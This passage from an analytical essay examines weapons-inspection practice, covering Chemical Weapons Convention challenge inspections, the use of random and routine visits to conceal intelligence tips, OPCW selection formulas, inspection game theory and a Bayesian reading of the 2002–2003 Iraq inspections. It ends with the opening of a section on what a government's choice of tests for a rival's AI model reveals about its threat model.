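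Asada thinks the public may treat an inspection that finds nothing as proof of innocence, which would leave the accusing government worse off than if it had never asked. The workshop wanted governments to say in advance that they did not expect to find a smoking gun, only "a whiff of cordite". Greengarden points out that a state can also ask again, because the convention sets no limit on the number of requests. But a second request would look weaker if the first inspection had found nothing, and the council might judge it abusive.

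Fear of retaliation seems well founded, at least for the United States. When it accused Iran in 2003, Iran accused it of violations in return. A 1998 U.S. law allows the President to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Asada notes that such a refusal would breach the convention, so a retaliatory request could force the United States to choose between opening a sensitive site and breaking the treaty it was trying to enforce. Israel has signed the convention but not ratified it, and Stricker says one of its concerns is that other states might demand inspections of its nuclear facilities.

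Greengarden proposes that several states make a request jointly, so that none of them is an obvious target for retaliation. He also expects the council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous. The joint request may help, but he underestimates how hard the voting rule makes it to block a request. Any request goes ahead if eleven members stay away or vote against blocking it, whether it comes from the United States or Syria. The states with enough intelligence to name a suspicious site also tend to have many sites of their own that they would prefer to keep closed to inspectors.

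Requesting a challenge inspection has probably become more diplomatically damaging over time. The workshop's participants observed that hundreds of routine inspections had made those visits normal, while the first challenge inspection would be an international event. They thought many countries would regard a request without private consultations as an insult. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust consultations first. The European Union disagrees, and the Convention's text supports its position: members "should, whenever possible" try to clarify the matter first, without prejudice to their right to request an inspection. Consulting first would put a government with a time-sensitive tip at a disadvantage, because the other side has up to ten days to answer and can use them to clear the site.

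The inspected state might also refuse to let the inspectors in. Workshop participants thought that a government with chemical shells in a building would rather take the blame for refusing than let inspectors find them. Stricker names fear of refusal and fear of retaliation as the main reasons for the lack of requests. Other governments would still learn something from a refusal, but they would also see that the convention's strongest tool can fail.

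Most people who discuss these explanations want governments to use the procedure or press a particular country harder. The workshop called a first request long overdue, and Greengarden argued for one. Stricker works for the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies. After opposition groups and witnesses alleged that Iran had used toxic chemicals against protesters in January 2026, she urged the United States to declassify what it could, seek a formal finding that Iran was violating the convention and issue an ultimatum. She expected Iran to refuse access to any OPCW investigation of the alleged attacks.

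Israel could not have requested an inspection of Iran, because only members of the convention can request one. In July 2025 it told the OPCW that it had bombed a complex where Iran was developing weapons based on the opioid fentanyl. Naming the complex at that point revealed little that the bombing had not already revealed, but the bombing had also left much less for inspectors to examine.

Members also have less confrontational ways to raise a suspicion. Some have settled their concerns through the convention's clarification procedure. In 2014 the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission to investigate reported chlorine attacks in Syria. In 2024 Ukraine asked the OPCW to investigate the suspected use of choking agents and riot-control chemicals against its troops, and laboratories confirmed that the chemicals were present. Ukraine could make that request without naming any site in Russia, so it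 revealed nothing about what it knew of Russian factories. But inspectors could not tell from samples taken in a Ukrainian trench where the chemicals had been made.

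## Hiding a tip among routine and random inspections

A challenge inspection shows the inspected state that another government suspects it. A visit to a site that inspectors might have picked at random reveals much less, so a state with a tip can use such a visit to help conceal it.

In the 500-site example, inspectors made 20 random visits a year, and a single visit to the hidden store raised the government's suspicion of a leak from 10 to 69 per cent. If they make 100 random visits instead, the store has a 20 per cent chance of an innocent visit each year, and the new estimate is

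(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31 per cent.

The government may still look for an informant at 31 per cent, but luck is now the likelier explanation for the visit.

### What cover costs

The extra 80 visits need inspectors. The OPCW (2025) reports that in 2024 it made 137 visits to ordinary chemical plants, which took 1,141 inspector-days, or a little over eight days each. At that rate, cover in the example would cost:

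| Random visits a year | Chance of an innocent visit to the store | Suspicion after one visit | Inspector-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 69% | 170 |
| 50 | 10% | 47% | 420 |
| 100 | 20% | 31% | 830 |
| 200 | 40% | 18% | 1,670 |
| 400 | 80% | 10% | 3,330 |

The last row is the only one in which a visit reveals nothing, because an innocent visit is as likely there as one prompted by a leak. The OPCW spent 3,530 inspector-days on all its inspections and special missions worldwide in 2024, and complete cover in this one country would take nearly that many. The first few dozen extra visits provide most of the cover.

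Concentrating the 20 visits on a few prominent sites makes it easier to hide a tip about one of them without adding visits. But that leaves no visits to hide a tip about any other site, so such a tip becomes more dangerous to use.

### What gives a tip-led visit away

Random visits protect a tip only if the tip-led visit looks like the others. If teams bring ground-penetrating radar on nine in ten tip-led visits but only one in ten random visits, seeing the radar multiplies the odds of a leak by nine and raises the government's suspicion from 31 to 80 per cent. That is higher than it would have been with only 20 random visits and no radar. An unusual hour or an unfamiliar specialist on the team can raise suspicion in the same way.

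A challenge inspection can't hide a tip among routine visits because its rules make it easy to tell apart from them. Under *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, only inspectors specially designated for the purpose may carry one out, and the inspected state gets 12 hours' notice before the team lands. For a routine visit to an ordinary chemical plant, the state gets at least 120 hours' notice before the team reaches the plant.

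The inspectorate also has to keep secret how it chose each site. If it publishes its lottery results, the inspected state can tell that any visit not on the list was made for another reason.

### Quotas

Many agreements limit the number of inspections a year, which makes it harder to hide one based on a tip among routine ones. A state with few visits has to use each one on its strongest suspicion, and the other side knows this.

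The best-known dispute over such a quota came in the talks on banning nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy. The two sides did not agree on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

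Suppose that 50 tremors a year remained unexplained (an invented figure). Three visits chosen at random would give inspectors a 6 per cent chance of examining any particular tremor, and seven would give them 14 per cent. Neither is much of a deterrent, so Washington would have sent its inspectors to the tremors that looked most like bombs. Soviet scientists, who knew which tremors were bombs, could then have worked out which signals the Americans found hard to read. If they had tested in secret and no inspectors came, they would have learned roughly how large an explosion they could set off without prompting an inspection. With seven visits, the Americans could have used a few on doubtful cases, which would have made their choices slightly less revealing.

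The number of inspections a state asks for could be a clue to how many tremors it expects to be unable to identify, though in 1963 it was probably a poor one. Daley argues that both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, also had a quota, but its inspections revealed much less about the inspecting state's intelligence. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers and eight at places that held only non-deployed weapons. The inspectors named the base after they landed. At a missile base, their hosts told them how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors then picked one missile to check.

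The inspectors had to pick a missile on every visit, so their choice was not an accusation. At a base with 50 missiles, a state with a tip about one of them could have picked that one without revealing the tip. The sites were all declared and fairly few, and unused inspections did not carry over to the following year, so a side had no reason to hold them back until it had a strong suspicion. A small quota therefore makes a tip hardest to hide when inspections are optional and there are many possible targets, as in 1963.

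New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

### The draw for chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most elaborate selection rule in use. It applies to what the convention calls "other chemical production facilities", plants that make organic chemicals in quantity but none of the chemicals on the convention's lists. Part IX of the Verification Annex, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, requires the OPCW's staff to pick these plants at random, weighted by three factors:

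- a fair geographical spread
- what the staff know about the plant and its activities
- proposals by member states, on a basis that the members were to agree later

The OPCW has changed how it selects plants for inspection several times. According to *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015), before 2008 a computer first drew a country, with equal odds for each, and then a plant in that country. A country's only plant was therefore 100 times as likely to be drawn as any one plant in a country with 100.

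The current method, which the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) sets out, draws the plant in one step. Half of a plant's chance depends on geography. In each pool of plants, a country with n plants gets 1 + √n/2 points, which its plants share equally. A country's only plant gets 1.5 points and each of 100 plants gets 0.06, so the gap has narrowed to 25 times. The other half depends on a relevance score:

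A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

- N is the number of plants on the site that make the chemicals in question.
- M is 3 if the site makes between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year, and otherwise 1.
- G is 1, 3 or 7, depending on the type of product.
- P is 7 if any plant makes a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, and otherwise 1.
- A is 1 if inspectors have not visited for ten years, and otherwise the number of years since the last visit divided by ten.

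A site that nobody has inspected, with four plants, medium output and the highest values of G and P, scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 = 1,176. A small site with one plant may score 1.

The staff then sort each country's uninspected plants by score into three equal pools. The top pool gets 85 per cent of the visits to new sites, the middle pool 10 per cent and the bottom pool 5 per cent. The OPCW describes this split as a balance between targeting and deterrence. The staff set aside a further share of visits for plants that inspectors have already seen. After several simulations, the staff freeze the data and the director-general runs the program.

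The score has much less influence than the formula suggests. According to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), plants scoring 100 or more made up 22 per cent of the sites open to inspection in 2022 and 40 per cent of the planned visits. Each was therefore only about 2.4 times as likely to be selected as a plant with a lower score, and within a pool the score made almost no difference.

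This helps hide a tip, because any declared plant above the size threshold can be visited. The number of visits also varies widely between countries by chance. Countries with 105 to 160 plants could expect between two and nine visits in 2022, so a government that received nine had little reason to think anyone had singled it out. But a quick return to the same plant is now harder to attribute to chance, because the OPCW changed the method in 2019 to make such returns rarer.

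Any one plant is still unlikely to be visited. In 2024 inspectors visited 137 of 4,441 plants, or 3 per cent. If a tip-led visit could pass for one of these, it would raise a 10 per cent suspicion to about 74 per cent. The OPCW cannot make many more visits, because the convention limits how many each country can receive in a year under this rule and the similar one for the least dangerous listed chemicals combined. The limit is three plus 5 per cent of the country's declared plants, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 500 declared plants could receive at most 20 visits, so the 100 in the example would break the treaty.

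### Proposals by states

The third weighting factor could have let a state use a tip to influence the random selection of plants. A government would propose a plant, which would raise the plant's odds of selection. If the plant was selected, its owner could not tell whether anybody had proposed it.

The members were supposed to settle how proposals would be used in the draw at their regular conference in the third year after the convention entered into force, but they did not. The OPCW's 2011 method leaves proposals out, so the OPCW calls it an interim measure. It still did so in March 2023, and no published version of the draw has included proposals.

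A leaked American cable from 2004, WikiLeaks' *Cable 04THEHAGUE349*, describes a serious attempt to hide tips among other inspections, a Swiss and American plan under which states would give "nomination points" to plants. Diplomats worried that a group of states might coordinate their nominations against one country. They found that collusion could matter a lot if few states took part but mattered little if many did, so the average of the points would count in full only once at least 25 countries had submitted nominations.

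That safeguard would also have protected informants, because averaging would have hidden a single nomination. For the same reason, one nomination would hardly have changed a plant's odds of being inspected. Even a government with good evidence about a plant probably would not have gotten it inspected.

The draw currently uses declared data and past inspections, so a tip cannot affect which plants are selected. Although the draw can protect a plant from being singled out, it cannot hide another government's wish to see that plant.

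### Random dates

The IAEA carries out short-notice random inspections at some plants that make reactor fuel. The operator knows that inspectors will come but not when. At some of these plants, the operator makes a daily record of what has arrived and what is due to leave, and cannot alter it later. Inspectors can compare these records with what they find and draw conclusions about the days when they were absent.

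Frequent random inspections help hide the fact that a visit was timed to follow a tip. Suppose a source reports that something suspicious will happen at the plant in a particular week. If inspectors make one visit a year on a random date, the chance that it falls in that week is about 2 per cent, so a visit that week raises the inspected state's suspicion of a leak from 10 per cent to 82 per cent. With six random visits a year, the chance is about 11 per cent, and the suspicion rises only to 45 per cent.

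Hiding a tip this way works only at plants the agency already visits. Many states have also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency access to more places but bars it from checking a state's extra declarations mechanically or systematically. This rule spares states a heavy burden, but it also means that a visit to an unusual place probably has a specific reason.

### When an inspector should randomise

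Inspectors had reasons to draw lots before anyone thought of protecting informants, and the theory of inspection games explains them. Suppose that a state gains g by hiding weapons at a site for a year, loses L if inspectors catch it, and gets nothing if it keeps its promise. Inspectors visit with probability q and always find what is there. Cheating does not pay if

(1 − q)g ≤ qL, which means q ≥ g/(g + L).

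In the 500-site example, 20 random visits give each site a q of 4 per cent, which deters cheating only if the penalty is at least 24 times the gain. With 100 visits, a penalty of four times the gain is enough.

A predictable plan cannot deter cheating at every site unless inspectors can visit them all. The chance of a visit, q, will be 1 at some sites and zero at the others, and the state will cheat where it is zero. Inspectors should randomise whenever they have fewer visits than sites and the other side can learn or guess their plan. They should go more often where cheating is more tempting, but every site that could be used for cheating should have some chance of a visit. The OPCW does this by giving its bottom pool 5 per cent of new visits.

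Inspections are also expensive. If an inspector were sure that the state was complying, he would stay at home, and then the state would cheat, so in equilibrium both sides randomise. If a visit costs c and catching a violation is worth d, the state cheats with probability c/d, which leaves the inspector indifferent between visiting and staying at home. A heavier penalty lets him make fewer visits but does not reduce cheating. Maschler showed in 1966 that the inspector does better if he can announce his rate of visits, q, in advance and the state believes him. He can then set q slightly above the threshold at which the state is indifferent between cheating and complying, so that it has no reason to cheat.

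Quotas complicate matters because the inspected state can count how many inspections remain. In a model that Melvin Dresher developed at the RAND Corporation in 1962, an inspector has fewer inspections than there are occasions to cheat. With two occasions and one inspection, suppose the inspector gains 1 if he catches a violation, loses 1 if he misses one, and gets zero if none takes place. He should use his inspection on the first occasion with probability one-third. If he always used it then, the other side could wait and cheat safely on the second. Similarly, under a quota of three inspections a year, the Soviet Union would have had six months to test without inspection if the third had taken place by June.

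### Does a lottery waste good intelligence?

An intelligence officer who knows where the weapons are stored has good reason to dislike purely random inspections, which can send inspectors to hundreds of innocent plants first. Even with 100 visits a year, random selection leaves an 80 per cent chance that nobody inspects the store that year, and the weapons may have moved by the next.

But the officer does not have to wait for the draw to select the site in the tip. Inspectors can make 100 random visits and one that is not random, without revealing which is which. Checking the tip then takes one extra visit. The random visits also deter cheating at sites that no informant has reported, and a government cannot misdirect them by planting a false tip, because a fair draw chooses the sites.

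Inspectors reveal less with each visit if they don't act on every tip. With 100 random visits and only a 0.3 chance that a leak leads to a visit, a visit to the store raises the inspected government's estimate of the chance of a leak to just 14 per cent, but most tips go unused.

Routine and random inspections are least able to hide a tip about an undeclared site, which is where a hidden store is most likely to be. The OPCW selects only from plants that states have declared, and the IAEA conducts random inspections only at declared facilities, so neither would hide a tip about, say, a dairy. For that, a country would have to let foreign inspectors into its dairies at random, and Iraq accepted inspections of that kind only after losing a war.

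## Reading an inspection that finds nothing: Iraq in 2002–2003

Inspectors resumed work in Iraq on 27 November 2002 after four years away. They could enter any building in the country without notice, and American and British intelligence agencies suggested places to look. When the inspectors left on 18 March 2003, the day before the war began, they had found no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain went to war anyway, and later learned that Iraq had no stockpiles of these weapons.

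### What the inspectors found

UNMOVIC took over UNSCOM's share of the work, and the IAEA again handled the nuclear side.

| Count | Inspections | Sites | Sites new to inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNMOVIC, to 14 February 2003 | over 400 | over 300 | – |
| UNMOVIC, to late February | over 550 | about 350 | 44 |
| UNMOVIC, whole period | 731 | 411 | 88 |
| IAEA, whole period | 237 | 148 | 27 |

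Published totals differ mainly because they stop at different dates. The February figures come from ReliefWeb's *No illicit weapons found so far but more 'credible' proof from Iraq* and a quarterly report by UNMOVIC (2003), and the final ones from the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The Associated Press' *Inspectors have covered CIA's sites of 'concern'* counted almost 400 inspections by January, probably because it included the IAEA's. The two final totals add up to 968, but that sum may count some of UNMOVIC and the IAEA's joint visits twice.

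The number of sites that came from national intelligence is harder to determine. By January, inspectors had visited 13 places that the American and British agencies had named as major concerns, according to the Associated Press. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's head, later said that inspectors had checked around three dozen sites on American and British information, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Hans Blix says US and Britain relied on flawed information*. The CIA said it had prepared files on 67 sites for the inspectors.

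The tips led to finds in three cases. An article on the IAEA's website quotes Blix's list: a stash of nuclear documents, some missile boosters and several empty warheads for chemical weapons. If his figure of three dozen sites was right, about one in twelve produced anything. In June 2003 the Los Angeles Times (2003) quoted him as saying that the three finds "did not relate to weapons of mass destruction". That is a little too dismissive of the warheads, which, though empty, were made for chemical weapons.

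The best result was a set of documents on enriching uranium with lasers. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported in February that a tip, apparently from Washington, had led inspectors to a scientist's house, where they found the 2,000 pages. But the papers described work Iraq had done before 1991, according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003).

The only working weapons that UNMOVIC judged illegal were Al Samoud 2 missiles, which Iraq itself had declared. The missile had flown further than the permitted 150 kilometres in tests, as Blix explained to the Security Council in *Report by Hans Blix*. Inspectors had supervised the destruction of 50 of the 75 deployed missiles by the time they had to leave. Iraq had also declared almost all of the weapons destroyed before 1998, as Blix pointed out in his *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council on the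 thirteenth quarterly* (2003). Even if Iraq had hidden many weapons, a tip would rarely have led inspectors straight to one.

### What Iraq could learn

Each visit to an innocent building could show Iraqi officials a little more of what Washington and London wrongly believed. The most revealing visits were to sites that the two governments had not already named in public, since visits to the named sites added almost nothing. The visit to the scientist's house, by contrast, let Iraq infer that somebody knew what he kept at home.

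Saddam Hussein had assumed that the United States must know he had disarmed. The inspectors' repeated visits to empty sites were good evidence that it did not, but it is unclear whether he drew that conclusion. In the last six weeks before the invasion, Iraq made considerable efforts to explain old discrepancies and dig up the remains of destroyed weapons, but the American army gathering on its borders is enough to explain those efforts.

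Iraq could do little with the knowledge in any case. Resolution 1441, which the Security Council passed in November 2002, gave it a last chance to make a full declaration. Blix had hoped Iraq would use this chance to reveal its weapons and blame some general, but he told the Iraq Inquiry (2010) that it was "very hard for them to declare any weapons when they didn't have any". Saddam may also have had a reason to leave some doubt about whether he had weapons. At a hearing published in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2005), the committee's chairman said the Iraq Survey Group had shown that Saddam kept his position ambiguous to deter his neighbours.

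### What the inspectors could learn

Blix had suspected that Iraq was hiding weapons, most likely anthrax. When inspectors found nothing at the suggested sites, he lost confidence in the tips faster than he changed his mind about the weapons. He said he was "disappointed" with the American and British intelligence (Penketh 2003, *Blix*). He also found it odd that governments could be entirely certain the weapons existed but have no idea where they were (quoted in Rediff). Yet in June 2003 he told the Security Council that the lack of finds could mean either that Iraq had destroyed the weapons or had hidden them well.

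The IAEA's nuclear inspectors could conclude more from finding nothing than UNMOVIC could. Building a nuclear bomb takes a series of connected steps, so an inspector who finds evidence of one knows to look for the others. Blix thought nuclear work was the easiest kind to uncover and biological work probably the hardest. The IAEA could also show that its instruments worked. In December 2002 its staff took 91 samples from and around Iraq's main rivers and canals, and detected radioactive substances that Iraqi hospitals were using legally. Because the survey was sensitive enough to detect hospital waste, the fact that it found nothing else carries some weight. UNMOVIC had no equivalent way to check whether a visit to a warehouse would have revealed a hidden anthrax store.

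The IAEA could also test some of the claims directly. It established that documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were forgeries. It also investigated the aluminium tubes that the CIA believed were for centrifuges, and found no evidence that Iraq wanted them for anything except rockets. By March 2003 it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, though it said it had lacked the time to finish its review. But Robert Kelley, who was in charge of analysis for the IAEA's team in Iraq, writes in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* that by early 2003 the team knew "at a very high level of confidence" that there was no nuclear weapons effort. He wrote this twenty years later, after the answer was known, so the agency's report from the time is the safer guide to how confident it was.

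### What the Security Council could learn

The empty sites gave the Council evidence about whether Iraq still had weapons. They could not show what had happened to the weapons it used to have, which the Council's resolutions required Iraq to prove.

To answer that second question, inspectors took what Iraq said it had owned, subtracted what it said it had used against Iran or destroyed, and asked about the remainder. UNMOVIC's list of missing items was as long in March 2003 as it had been in November 2002. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that he had thought the Iraqis were very good bookkeepers, so he became suspicious when the figures did not tally. He later accepted that their records were not so good, especially from the end of the Gulf War, when soldiers had buried things in a hurry. Gaps in the accounts are strong evidence of concealment only if the records were carefully kept.

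Governments could therefore choose whichever accurate description of the record suited them. Blix told the Council it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that something existed because it was unaccounted for. In an article for the American government's news service, *Blix Says U.N. Weapons Inspections "Produced Little" Prior to War*, Aita (2003) presented the same report as a failure to solve the mystery of Iraq's missing weapons.

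In a 2004 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Blix argued that with more time, inspectors could have visited every site the intelligence agencies suspected. They would have found nothing, he argued, and launching the war would have become more difficult. Such a result could plausibly have influenced the undecided members of the Council. It is less clear that it would have influenced the US government, which had already seen several hundred inspections fail to find a weapon.

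### The sites the CIA did not share

One reply to inspections that found nothing is that the inspectors had not yet been to the right places. Members of the US Congress disagreed about whether the inspectors had been told about all of those places.

On 12 February 2003 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told senators that the CIA had briefed UNMOVIC and the IAEA on "all" of its high-value and moderate-value sites. He repeated this in writing on 6 March, and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, made the same claim that day. Senator Carl Levin, who had seen the classified numbers, told Tenet at the time that he was wrong. The CIA took almost a year to declassify them, and Levin (2004), in *Flawed Intelligence Assessments*, put its letter on the record. It had started with 550 suspect sites, picked out 150 where a find was more likely, and ranked those:

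| | High priority | Medium priority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites on the list | 37 | 68 | 105 |
| CIA shared some information | 33 | 51 | 84 |
| CIA supplied a briefing file | 21 | 30 | 51 |
| CIA supplied the file unasked | 20 | 25 | 45 |

So the CIA had shared nothing about 21 of the 105 sites. Levin concluded that Tenet's statements were false. He speculated that an honest answer would have made it harder to end the inspections and go to war.

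The agency replied that it had chosen the sites where inspectors had the best chance of finding something. It said that the inspectors already knew many of the others and that it had nothing new to add about those. This is a reasonable way to use inspectors' time, and the numbers are consistent with it. Of the 67 files the CIA supplied on its own initiative, only 45 concerned sites in the top two categories, so it was evidently not just working down its list. But the explanation does not make the word "all" accurate. The agency also did not claim that it had held the sites back to protect its sources, although that would have been the obvious excuse.

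The CIA insisted that it had given inspectors its best sites. If so, the visits that found nothing were the fairest test its intelligence was going to get, whereas they would be only weak evidence about whether Iraq had weapons if the CIA had withheld those sites. The 21 sites probably made no difference to the outcome, since the Iraq Survey Group went to 1,200 suspect sites after the invasion and found no stockpiles.

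### How far twenty empty visits should move a belief

An illustration with invented figures shows why an agency might shrug off results like these. Suppose its analysts are 90 per cent sure that the weapons exist. If they do exist, each tipped site has a 30 per cent chance of producing a find, independently of the others. Inspectors visit 20 sites and find nothing. The chance of that, if the weapons exist, is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If there are no weapons, it is certain. The analysts' new belief should be

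(0.9 × 0.0008) / (0.9 × 0.0008 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.7 per cent.

Now suppose the analysts also think there is an even chance that Iraq has a spy among the inspectors who betrays every visit in advance. With such a spy, all 20 visits come up empty whether or not the weapons exist. The chance of 20 empty visits, if the weapons exist, is now 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.0008, or about 0.5004, and the new belief is

(0.9 × 0.5004) / (0.9 × 0.5004 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 82 per cent.

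Another 200 empty visits would leave it at 82 per cent but would change the analysts' opinion of the inspectors, raising their belief in the spy from 50 to 91 per cent.

| Assumption | Belief in the weapons after 20 empty visits |
|---|---|
| No betrayal | 0.7% |
| 1% chance that every visit was betrayed | 9% |
| 10% chance that every visit was betrayed | 48% |
| 50% chance that every visit was betrayed | 82% |
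| Each visit separately has a 50% chance of betrayal | 26% |
| No betrayal, but only a 5% chance of a find at each site | 76% |
| No betrayal, and only a 1% chance of a find at each site | 88% |

The fourth and fifth rows both assume that half of all visits are betrayed on average. A single spy who betrays every visit would explain all 20 results at once, while scattered leaks would have to happen 20 separate times. Explanations like the single spy protect a belief best because they account for every failure in advance.

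Worthless tips have the same effect as a spy. If there is an even chance that every tip came from the same bad source, the belief again falls only from 90 to 82 per cent. But an agency cannot easily explain the failed searches this way, because its initial 90 per cent confidence probably came from the same sources as the tips. If it doubts those sources, it also has to lower that initial figure.

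The last two rows describe people who never thought inspectors could find anything. David Kay, who had led the nuclear inspectors in 1991, wrote before the war that even the best inspectors had "almost no chance" of discovering hidden weapons sites in a country the size of Iraq. *UN Inspection in Iraq Was No Sham* (Mathews 2004) quotes this as typical of how people misunderstood inspections, which depended as much on interviews, purchasing records and technical analysis as on driving from place to place. Anyone who agreed with Kay had no reason to change their mind when the sites were empty, or to suppose that a visit would test a tip. Kay went on to lead the Iraq Survey Group and told the Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong".

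### Was betrayal a reasonable assumption?

In the 1990s Iraq often learned in advance where UNSCOM inspectors were going, so an analyst in 2002 had good reason to worry about leaks. But by late February 2003 UNMOVIC had made more than 550 visits, all without notice, and reported that its inspectors had never seen convincing evidence that Iraq knew they were coming. This does not rule out a leak, since a well-run one would leave few signs. Still, UNSCOM had found burning files and freshly swept rooms, and the absence of such signs should have lowered the analyst's estimate of the chance of a leak from 50 per cent. If that estimate fell to 10 per cent, the cor­responding probability that Iraq had the weapons would fall to about even.

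The three successful tips are better evidence that a spy did not betray every visit. With advance warning, Iraq would have had time to clear 2,000 pages out of a scientist's house. The Iraqi authorities may not have known he had them, or may not have cared, but it is hard to believe that officials who knew of the visit in advance would have done nothing about a cache of nuclear papers.

### Did the agencies reason like this?

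The calculation shows that an agency could have kept its belief without making a mistake in arithmetic. The later inquiries describe something less careful.

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that "groupthink" had made CIA analysts unable to consider that they might be wrong about Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005). In the terms of the example, the analysts started with a belief of 100 per cent, which no number of empty visits can lower. The committee also found that the agencies had relied too heavily on UN inspectors before 1998 and had no human sources in Iraq after the inspectors left, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The analysts' confidence therefore came largely from old information, which new inspections should have displaced easily.

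The committee concentrated on the intelligence estimate of October 2002, which analysts had finished before the first inspector arrived. Its findings therefore explain why the agencies were so confident at first better than they explain why the agencies stayed confident.

*Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, a scholarly study of how the CIA treated the nuclear inspections, covers a longer period and makes a stronger claim. It argues that successive administrations had cast Iraq as the leading "rogue state" since the early 1990s, and that in this atmosphere the CIA focused on the little that inspectors had not established and never considered that they might have succeeded. The argument fits how the agencies behaved over a decade, including years when nobody was planning an invasion. But the record is incomplete, as the study acknowledges, and papers that are still secret may show that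 somebody at the CIA did raise the possibility.

Political pressure is the rival explanation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*, Republicans on the Senate committee noted that no analyst had complained of pressure, while Democrats said there was ample evidence of intimidation. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) compared earlier assessments with the October 2002 assessment and said the sudden change suggested undue influence but did not prove it.

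Kelley's account suggests that some officials never considered how to weigh the results. His team passed its findings to American officials, who generally ignored them. When he raised this with a contact at the American mission in Vienna, the man advised him to give up because "they don't want to hear what you have to say". Kelley has an interest in showing that his team was right and that Washington wouldn't listen. But President Bush and his secretary of state, Colin Powell, both repeated the claim that the tubes were for centrifuges in early 2003, after the inspectors had investigated it, which supports his account.

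Fear of leaks probably played some part, since American analysts had spent years studying what they called Iraq's "denial and deception". But an intelligence agency that believed a spy was ruining its tips would have wanted to find the spy, or would have stopped sending tips. Instead, the IAEA noticed that governments gave it more information towards the end, though still not much.

### Deciding before the visit

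A state can avoid most of this by writing down, before it makes a request, what it would conclude if the inspectors found nothing. It needs to estimate only how likely the inspectors are to find something if the tip is right, how likely the other side is to have warning, and how many failures it would take to change the state's mind. With the figures in the example and no betrayal, one empty visit lowers the belief only from 90 to 86 per cent. Five lower it to 60 per cent and ten to 20 per cent. An agency that had written down those numbers in November 2002 would have found it much harder to explain away the results in February.

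The state should also decide in advance what would count as evidence of a leak, because it is too easy to claim afterwards that the other side was warned. It can watch the site from the air for a few days before the visit. If trucks leave, the empty building supports the tip, as it did with the calutrons in 1991. If nothing leaves, the tip was probably wrong.

How much an empty site proves also depends on what the inspection is meant to rule out. Sellström, in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*, recalls that UNSCOM, for which he was a chief inspector, could never exclude a handful of missiles filled with nerve agent or dried anthrax, and that even so few would have threatened Iraq's neighbours. Twenty empty sites are strong evidence against a large arsenal spread over many depots, but much weaker evidence against something that fits in one garage. A government changes its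 accusation if it first alleges a large arsenal and then, when inspectors find nothing, says it had always been worried about a small one.

The requesting state can update its belief only if it hears what the inspectors found. UNMOVIC's rule was that intelligence should pass only from governments to inspectors, but Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that his staff had probably let suppliers know whether their tips had worked. Mathews wanted a regular two-way channel with safeguards. This would have helped agencies weed out bad sources, but after the UNSCOM scandal many governments would have suspected that it carried more than feedback on tips.

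The Security Council could have committed itself beforehand in the same way. Its resolution of December 1999 had done so in part, providing that the Council would consider suspending sanctions if inspectors reported 120 days of Iraqi cooperation. Resolution 1441 contained no such rule. It called for a report after 60 days and a Council meeting if the inspectors reported a violation. The members had not agreed what to do about a violation, let alone what to do if several hundred visits found no weapons.

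Sometimes no result would make any difference to the state requesting an inspection. It then learns nothing from the inspection, yet its request can still expose an informant. It may want the visit for another reason, such as to win over undecided governments or to give the other side an occasion to refuse. One witness told the Iraq Inquiry that the drafters of Resolution 1441 had meant it as a trigger for military action. Blix, who had welcomed the resolution, did not see it that way at the time.

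## Choosing which capabilities of a rival's AI model to test

A government that examines a rival's AI model has to choose which tasks to give it, just as UNMOVIC's inspectors had to choose which buildings to enter. It cannot test everything the model might do, so it puts together a test battery, the set of tasks on which it scores the model. It picks tasks that fit its threat model, its account of which harms it fears, from whom and by what route. A rival who sees the battery can try to reconstruct that account, much as Iraqi officials did with UNSCOM's questions.

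### What a battery can show

The fields a tester chooses are the easiest part to interpret. A tester that measures a model's skill at hacking but not at political persuasion is probably more worried about hacking.

The difficulty of the tasks suggests which threat the tester has in mind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its hacking tasks by the kind of person who could solve them, from a technically minded beginner to a specialist with ten or more years' experience, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Easy tasks fit a fear that the model will help amateurs commit crimes, while hard ones fit a fear of what it could add to a professional team or do alone.

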